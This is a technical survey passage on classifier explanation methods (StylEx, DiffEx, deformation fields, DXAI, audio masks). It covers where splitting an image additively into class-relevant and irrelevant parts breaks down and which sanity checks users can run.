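StylEx, from *Explaining in Style*, goes further by separating the evidence into attributes. It trains a GAN together with the classifier and requires each reconstructed image to get the same classifier output as the original. Without this requirement, a GAN trained on retinal scans might not reproduce the small signs of disease that the classifier depends on.

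A search procedure then raises and lowers each number in the generator's style code for many images and records how the classifier's output changes. It selects the number with the largest average effect, sets aside the images that number explains, and repeats the search on the rest. For cats and dogs, the selected numbers controlled attributes such as an open mouth, eye shape, and pointed or hanging ears.

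The advantage of codes is clearest for changes of shape. Changing a code can turn a pointed ear into a hanging one, and the viewer sees a normal ear in both pictures. In a difference image, this change appears as an ear with positive values in one place and an ear with negative values in another. Codes also show each attribute separately, while a single x_rel shows the ears, eyes and mouth all at once.

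Unlike the parts of an additive split, the two codes don't add up to the image, and neither can be viewed by itself because the decoder needs both. A viewer can't tell how much of a pixel's colour is evidence for the class. The viewer also can't see what the classes have in common unless someone chooses a neutral class code and decodes it.

### Two diffusion methods named DiffEx

Two groups have since replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, and both named the result DiffEx.

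*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) closely follows StylEx. An encoder compresses the image into a code, the classifier's output is appended to that code, and a diffusion model rebuilds the image from both. The method then trains small networks to find directions in the space of codes, aiming for each direction to affect different images similarly and to have a different effect from the other directions. It ranks these directions by how much they change the classifier's probability. Many directions alter the image without affecting the classifier, so the ranking separates relevant from irrelevant changes after the model has learned both.

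For a classifier of women and men, one direction shortened the hair and another added make-up. Microscope images are a more interesting application because people may not know what to look for in them. In breast cancer cells treated with a toxic compound, one direction removed the cytoplasm and all but one nucleus, another removed mainly the cytoplasm, and a third moved the nuclei closer together. For cells treated with nocodazole, the main direction scattered the Golgi apparatus, a known effect of the drug.

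These counterfactuals would make poor additive splits. On the breast cancer images, the structural similarity between the originals and the changed versions was only 0.22, where 1 means identical, so a difference image would mostly show cells that had appeared, disappeared or moved. Reconstruction error is not the problem, because the reconstructions had a mean squared error of at most 0.0007.

The other DiffEx, from *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024), needs no training for a new classifier. It first gives sample images to a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text. The model lists attributes in a hierarchy, such as facial hair, then beard, then particular styles of beard. An image editor based on a diffusion model then adds each attribute to a set of images, and the classifier scores the results.

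Testing every combination would take too long, so the search keeps only the best few groups at each level. It tests their subtypes and continues with those that raise the score further. In one case, a collar made a classifier of cats and dogs much more likely to predict dog, probably because more dogs wore collars in its training photographs. Some attributes had a large effect only in combination. Changing the lip colour or the eye make-up alone hardly affected a classifier of perceived age, but changing both made it classify the person as much younger.

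The attributes already have names, whereas users of StylEx and the method of Bourou and colleagues must name the attributes themselves. But the search can only find attributes that the language model listed, so it might miss an artefact of one hospital's scanner even if the classifier depended on it. Edits can also change more than the named attribute. Kazimi and colleagues asked 50 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, and the average ratings were 3.16 for birds and 3.20 for faces.

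### Do people understand counterfactuals better than saliency maps?

Mertes and colleagues ran the most detailed user study among these works. They explained a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 91.7% accuracy. They took their generators from CycleGAN, an image translator that learns from two unpaired sets of images, and added a loss for the classifier's response.

That loss was essential for changing the classifier's decision. The full method changed it for 94.68% of test images, while an ordinary CycleGAN trained on the same images did so for only 37.75%. Learning to translate between two labelled groups is therefore not enough to explain a particular classifier. This is also a concern for splits learned from labels alone.

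The study had 118 participants, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw one type of explanation: counterfactuals, LIME, or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the classifier's output back to the pixels. They predicted the classifier's decision for each of 12 X-rays, half of which it had got wrong. A slider blended the original X-ray with the counterfactual or the saliency map. After each prediction, participants learned what the classifier had decided.

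The table gives the counterfactual group's advantage as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. A value of 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

| Measure | Counterfactuals against LRP | Counterfactuals against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| predicting the classifier's decisions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
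| trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |

The prediction task gave counterfactuals an advantage that has little to do with understanding the classifier. A counterfactual always shows the opposite of the classifier's decision, so if the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier must have chosen pneumonia, and if they become cloudier, healthy. Participants could learn this rule from the feedback after a few images. The saliency maps showed only where the classifier had found evidence, because Mertes and colleagues left out negative values, which had confused people in a pilot study.

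The written descriptions are better evidence. Participants described in their own words what the classifier relied on, and two people scored whether each answer mentioned cloudy or clear lungs. Participants who had seen saliency maps more often named organs or regions, such as the abdomen or the spine. This supports the argument that a saliency map shows where the evidence is but not what it is.

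Pneumonia is a favourable case for this argument because cloudiness is a texture and appears where a healthy lung is clear. Mertes and colleagues say they can't tell whether the result would hold for objects or their positions. They also suspect that experts would find the changes exaggerated.

Kazimi and colleagues compared DiffEx with StylEx and Grad-CAM in a study with 35 people. Participants saw an image of a bird before and after an edit and chose the changed attribute from four options. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. But the DiffEx images came with the name of the attribute, so participants could read the answer. The difference between StylEx and Grad-CAM is more meaningful, though the task tested whether people could recognise an edit, not whether they understood the classifier.

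Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of VA-GAN, CD-VAE or DXAI. All of Kadar and Gilboa's experiments are computational, and their claim that a split is more informative than a saliency map is based on example pictures.

The study by Mertes and colleagues comes close to testing a split. Blending an image with its counterfactual gives (1 − β)x + βx_cf, which equals x − β(x − x_cf). Kadar and Gilboa use the same formula for the removal curve, with x_irr in place of x_cf. So participants who moved the slider toward the counterfactual saw the class-relevant part, x − x_cf, gradually disappear.

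But they never saw that part by itself, and the slider ended at a clear case of the other class rather than a neutral image. A study of DXAI could use the same slider and add a group that sees x_rel and x_irr as separate images. Participants could study the explanations first and then predict the classifier's decisions for new images without explanations, so that the direction of the change doesn't reveal the answer.

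## For which inputs and classes does a sum of two parts fail?

Kadar and Gilboa write that DXAI works best when the differences between classes are additive, such as colours, textures, or details like cars and tumours that are either present or absent. Classes can also differ in where a boundary lies, in a factor that multiplies the brightness, or in how two parts of an image relate. In those cases, even a perfect generator would produce an x_rel that is hard to read or is only one of several equally good ones.

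### A boundary that moves

Suppose a row of pixels runs from a bright organ into a dark background, and a disease has shrunk the organ by one pixel.

| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| input x | 200, 200, 200, 50, 50, 50 |
| healthy version, x_irr | 200, 200, 200, 200, 50, 50 |
| x_rel | 0, 0, 0, −150, 0, 0 |

In the full image, x_rel is a thin dark line along the organ's edge. The viewer must infer that the line means a smaller organ, although a dark thread lying on a healthy organ would look the same. The line's strength depends on the contrast at the boundary, so where the organ touches tissue with a value of 180, the same shift leaves a line of only −20.

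Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of Disease Evidence for Medical Images Using Adversarial Deformation Fields*, replaced VA-GAN's sum with a deformation. Their generator outputs an arrow φ(p) for every pixel p, and the healthy version is

x_irr(p) = x(p + φ(p)).

Each pixel of x_irr therefore takes its value from a nearby place in the patient's image. In the row above, the fourth pixel takes the value of the third. As in VA-GAN, a critic compares the results with real healthy images, but the penalty applies to differences between neighbouring arrows, which keeps the deformation smooth.

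Some patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease have a narrowed windpipe. On chest X-rays, the arrows showed this narrowing clearly, while VA-GAN's difference map showed only a dark, fuzzy change in the same place. On both chest X-rays and brain scans, the deformations also matched the changes observed in patients over time better than VA-GAN's maps did.

In *Going Beyond Saliency Maps*, Liu, Adeli and colleagues (2021) used deformations to explain a trained classifier. Their network warps a brain scan until the classifier's score for Alzheimer's disease changes by a set amount, and a map shows which regions expanded or shrank. When they added the disease to a healthy person's scan this way, the fluid-filled ventricles grew and the brain tissue shrank.

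A deformation can only move values that are already in the image, so it can't represent a change of colour or texture. Combining it with an additive map would cover both movement and these changes, but the same difference could then often be explained either way. For example, the shrunken organ could be explained by moving its edge or by darkening pixels.

### Light that multiplies

The brightness of a surface in a photograph is roughly the light that falls on it times its reflectance, the share of that light it reflects. Suppose the surface has a reflectance of 0.8 in one class, and a neutral surface would have 0.4.

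| Light | Input | x_irr | x_rel | Difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full (1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| half (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.69 |

In both rows the surface reflects twice as much light as a neutral one, so the evidence is the same, but x_rel is half as strong in half light. A generator that takes the whole image as input can estimate the light and still produce the right x_irr. But the viewer can't compare the strength of x_rel between two photographs, or between the sunny and shaded sides of one object.

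Splitting the logarithm of the image would solve this problem, because logarithms turn a product into a sum, but it would create a new problem for additive disturbances. If haze adds 0.1 to every value in the table, the differences of logarithms become 0.59 and 0.51.

Multiplication can also change the sign of x_rel. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built synthetic images in which a class-defining shape multiplies a noisy background whose values fall above and below zero. If the shape halves the background, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.3 and x_rel is −0.3, while a pixel of −0.4 becomes −0.2 and x_rel is +0.2. Over many images, x_rel at a given pixel averages zero. The two classes then have the same average image, so the earlier argument that the smallest distribution-matching change leaves the suppressor alone no longer applies.

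### Evidence in a combination

Suppose an image has two patches, each dark (0) or light (1) with equal probability, and the class is whether they match, as in the XOR problem. Knowing only one patch doesn't help predict the class, but changing either patch flips the class.

Let the classifier's output for patches a and b be (2a − 1)(2b − 1), which is 1 if the patches match, −1 if they differ, and 0 (neutral) if either is mid-grey. The table shows four ways to split the matching input (1, 1). The last two columns give the accuracy, over many inputs, of the best new classifier that receives only one of the parts.

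| How to make x_irr | x_irr | x_rel | Output for x_irr | Accuracy from x_irr | Accuracy from x_rel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey out the first patch | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| grey out the second patch | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| grey out both | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| average the first two rows | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

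The first two splits satisfy both neutrality and independence, and they are the smallest possible changes. But their x_rel carries no class information either, because that information is in the combination of the two patches' colours, and each part shows only one of them. There is also no reason to prefer one of these splits to the other, and their average isn't neutral.

Greying out both patches is the most defensible choice, but it changes twice as much as necessary, so a method that looks for the smallest change would reject it. It can also mislead readers into thinking that brightness is the evidence, because x_rel shows two bright patches for the input (1, 1). For (0, 0), which belongs to the same class, x_rel shows two dark patches.

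Saliency maps have the same difficulty. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows that integrated gradients, starting from a blank input, gives an XOR network's two features the same attributions when both are on as when both are off. The paper instead assigns importance to pairs of features, which neither a saliency map nor a sum of two images can display. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) describes a common importance measure for tree-based models that assigns all the importance to one of the two features, much like the first two rows of the table.

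### Invented, blurred and hidden detail

The remaining failures come from the generator, so they can also affect classes that differ additively.

A generator that learns to match a distribution may add features that its input lacks. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained CycleGAN to turn one type of brain scan into another. Half of the original scans had tumours, but the share of target scans with tumours varied from 0% to 100%. They then ran a separate classifier on the translations of 300 new scans. It detected tumours more often when a larger share of the target scans had them. CycleGAN had added tumours to healthy brains and removed them from diseased ones.

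A split is meant to remove the tumour, but it can also remove or add any other feature that is more common in one class. Suppose 10% of patients and 30% of healthy people have an old scar unrelated to the disease. To match the healthy scans exactly, VA-GAN's generator has to add a scar to the scans of 20 of every 90 patients without one. Their x_irr then shows a scar they never had, and their x_rel shows its negative. Penalizing the size of the change discourages this but can't rule it out, because an exact match requires the added scars. Choosing training images so that scars are equally common in both groups would help, but only if someone knows about the scars.

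According to *CHEM* (2025), researchers have not agreed on how to detect or measure invented detail in image processing.

If a method calculates x_rel by subtraction, any detail the generator blurs ends up in x_rel. DXAI avoids this by generating x_rel in a separate branch, but it can lose evidence instead. For example, if no branch reproduces a tabby cat's stripes, they appear in neither part.

A generator's output can also contain hidden information. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was plain grey there, but the photograph CycleGAN rebuilt from it had the dots in the right places. Increasing the map's contrast revealed a faint, fine pattern that encoded the missing details. Adding noise with a standard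 deviation of about three of the 256 brightness levels disrupted the reconstruction, as did JPEG compression.

CycleGAN hid the details because its training penalizes any difference between the original photograph and the rebuilt one. The methods that produce Xie and colleagues' class codes and Liu and colleagues' deformations use a similar loss, but DXAI does not.

DXAI has another incentive to use faint patterns, since x_irr has to change the classifier's output while staying close to the input. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs adds up 65,536 grey pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, each with a weight of 0.005 or −0.005, and gives a photograph a 0.96 probability of being a cat. Changing every pixel by 0.01, little more than one brightness level, can lower the log-odds by

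65,536 × 0.005 × 0.01 ≈ 3.3.

The probability falls to about 0.48. This x_irr is nearly neutral and has a tiny reconstruction loss, but it still shows the whole cat, so a viewer would conclude that the ears and fur don't matter to the classifier. x_rel would look blank, or like a texture if the software stretched its contrast.

DXAI's discriminator should prevent the extreme case, because it would have to accept an obvious cat as a dog. It is more plausible that the generators remove the cat's most striking features and a faint pattern causes the rest of the change in the classifier's output. Kadar and Gilboa don't report a test for this.

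### More classes and other kinds of data

The published tests of DXAI used two to four classes wherever Kadar and Gilboa give the number, and the objects fill much of the frame. For example, they cut the aerial photographs into 256 × 256-pixel patches and kept only those containing at least 70% of a car or no car. Even on the animal photographs, which the classifier recognised almost perfectly, some background appeared in the class-relevant part, x_rel. Kadar and Gilboa suggest that the classifier may use the background, but the generators may also have changed it unnecessarily.

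DXAI's design makes it hard to use with many classes. The first branch is zero for every class except the input's own, so the same x_irr has to pass as a realistic member of whichever other class is selected during training. An image might look halfway between a dog's face and a fox's, but no image could pass as a member of all 1,000 classes when they include goldfish and violins. A user could compare only similar classes, such as breeds of dog, but x_rel would then show only what distinguishes the input from those classes. CD-VAE has no such requirement and has been trained on 203 classes, but the class could still be identified from its x_irr.

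A sum suits sound better than photographs, because sound waves add when they reach a microphone, whereas an object in a photograph hides what is behind it. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) presents L-MAC, which works on a spectrogram X, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A network produces a mask M that splits X into M·X and (1 − M)·X. The network learns to keep the classifier's confidence in its original class high on M·X and to reduce it on (1 − M)·X. L-MAC then turns M·X back into sound so that a person can listen to it.

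When given only the part of a noisy recording that L-MAC selected, the classifier chose its original class for 42% of recordings, compared with 33% for Grad-CAM. The recordings came from 50 classes, such as environmental sounds. L-MAC did best of the methods compared, but the classifier still chose a different class in most cases. A mask also can't separate two sounds that have the same frequency at the same moment.

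*AnomSep* (Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues, 2026) separates a security recording into normal and anomalous sound. It first reconstructs as much of the recording as it can from a dictionary of typical frequencies, then refines both parts with a neural network. It uses the energy of the anomalous part to decide whether to raise an alarm, so a guard can listen to exactly the sound that caused it. In the earlier methods it aims to improve, voices that the dictionary couldn't reproduce leaked into the anomalous part and caused false alarms, much as blurred detail leaks into x_rel.

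*Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) notes that its method can identify the most important component of a piece of music, but not which aspect of that component matters. For example, the method could identify the drums without showing whether their rhythm or tone was decisive.

Text has no obvious counterpart to this sum. If a computer stores "good" as word 412 and "film" as word 87, the difference, 325, is the number of an unrelated word. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, which can be subtracted, but the result need not correspond to any word. Point clouds, which describe an object by a list of points in space, have a similar problem. The points have no fixed order, so subtracting one cloud from another requires deciding which points to pair, and the result is a set of movements, not a second object. Generators for labelled point clouds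 exist, such as those in *Guided and Unguided Conditional Diffusion Mechanisms* (2025), but nobody seems to have published a split of this kind for point clouds or text.

### Would diffusion models help?

Kadar and Gilboa hope that diffusion models will improve on their GANs. Better generators could reduce blur but would not affect the three problems of the additive form. For example, a perfect diffusion model would still turn a moved edge into a thin line.

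Diffusion models also still generate false details. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives six-fingered hands and misaligned eyes as examples. *RODS* (2025) warns that models trained mostly on healthy scans may erase tumours or add false lesions. A split needs the tumour erased from x_irr, but a false lesion added to x_irr would appear as its negative in x_rel.

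More encouragingly, Premkumar (2026), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, found that class labels are related to an image's semantic content (what it shows) and hardly at all to its fine detail. In the main experiment, an encoder gave a diffusion model one code for the steps with little noise, where only fine detail is missing, and another for the noisier steps. Neither network received labels. For handwritten digits, the code for the noisier steps separated the digits clearly, while the other code showed hardly any grouping by digit.

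In the same work, the information that images share with their labels was about 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 of the total that the models stored. This ratio is weaker evidence, because a label for one of ten equally common classes can carry at most 3.3 bits, no matter where in the image the class-relevant features are.

If the finding holds more widely, a diffusion model could make x_irr by changing the semantic content and then filling in new detail. Diffusion counterfactuals work in a similar way. The model starts from a partly noised input and removes the noise while steering towards another class (*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, 2026).

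New detail in x_irr also appears in x_rel, because x_rel is the input minus x_irr. Suppose the class evidence changes 5% of the pixels by 0.3, and newly generated hairs and grain change every pixel by 0.05. The evidence contributes 0.015 to the average absolute value of x_rel and the detail contributes 0.05, so more than three quarters of x_rel has nothing to do with the class. The image x_irr might look excellent even though x_rel is mostly noise. To avoid this, the method would have to keep the input's fine detail wherever the semantic content stays the same.

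Premkumar's result describes the data, so a particular classifier may still rely on fine detail. The result also doesn't apply to every set of classes. When Kadar and Gilboa separated clean faces from noisy ones, the classes differed in fine detail, and adding noise to the input would have destroyed that detail.

*Diff-Def* (2024) trains a diffusion model to produce a deformation instead of pixels. The method deforms an existing average brain image, so it can't introduce unrealistic brightness values, and the deformation shows where the shape changed. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing diffusion model to explain a trained classifier without any dataset, but it produces example pictures of the features that the classifier responds to and does not split the input.

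### Checks a user can run

The easiest check is the reconstruction error, x − (x_irr + x_rel). For DXAI, this shows what the branches failed to reproduce. Its location matters as well as its average size, because an error concentrated on a cat's face is more serious than the same amount spread over the background. For methods that calculate x_rel by subtraction, the error is always zero, so this check cannot reveal a problem. If such a method produces healthy images from any scan, one can test it on healthy scans that were not used in training. Anything that appears in x_rel is then the generator's error.

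The next test is to train a new classifier on x_irr and evaluate it on unseen images, as Yang and colleagues did for CD-VAE. High accuracy means class information has leaked into x_irr, although for DXAI that isn't necessarily a fault. Training another classifier on x_rel is also useful. If both classifiers do no better than chance, as in the first two splits of the patches, the evidence is probably in a combination of the two parts.

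Compressing x_irr slightly as a JPEG and running the explained classifier on it again can reveal hidden patterns. If x_irr was neutral before and the classifier now labels it a cat, its neutrality depended on a faint pattern. The original photograph should be compressed the same way as a control. Adding noise is a common alternative, and *StegoGAN* (2024) notes that a little noise on each pixel usually destroys what CycleGAN-type methods hide. But a noise test can miss patterns aimed at a classifier. In the example with 65,536 pixels, random noise as strong as the pattern would typically change the log-odds by only about 0.01, compared with 3.3 for the pattern.

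Training the generators again from a second random start takes time but needs no new data. Features that appear in x_rel in only one run are doubtful. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained each of their models five times and reported the average scores. Runs that agree can still make the same mistake, as in the two-pixel example, where the nearest neutral image is wrong in the same way every time.

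Planting evidence in the inputs is the most informative check because we then know the right answer. A hospital could take healthy scans, add a faint mark to half of them, train a classifier to detect the mark, and see whether x_rel shows only the mark. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on images of four blurred spots, two of which were brighter on average in one class. Their method's difference images matched the true pattern better than four saliency methods did.

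Planting one additive mark would test only the easiest case. A fuller test would also plant a shifted boundary, a change that multiplies the brightness, and a pair of patches that must match. Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on datasets that include close equivalents: shapes that move and rotate, shapes that multiply the background, and an XOR of two shapes.

In planted tests, Clark and colleagues usually got worse explanations when neighbouring background pixels were correlated, which turns some of those pixels into suppressors. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, found the same drop on smaller versions of the images and partly reversed it by removing the correlations before training. A simple edge detector is a good control because it ignores the classifier. On correlated backgrounds, it found the moving shapes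 and the XOR shapes better than nearly all 16 methods.
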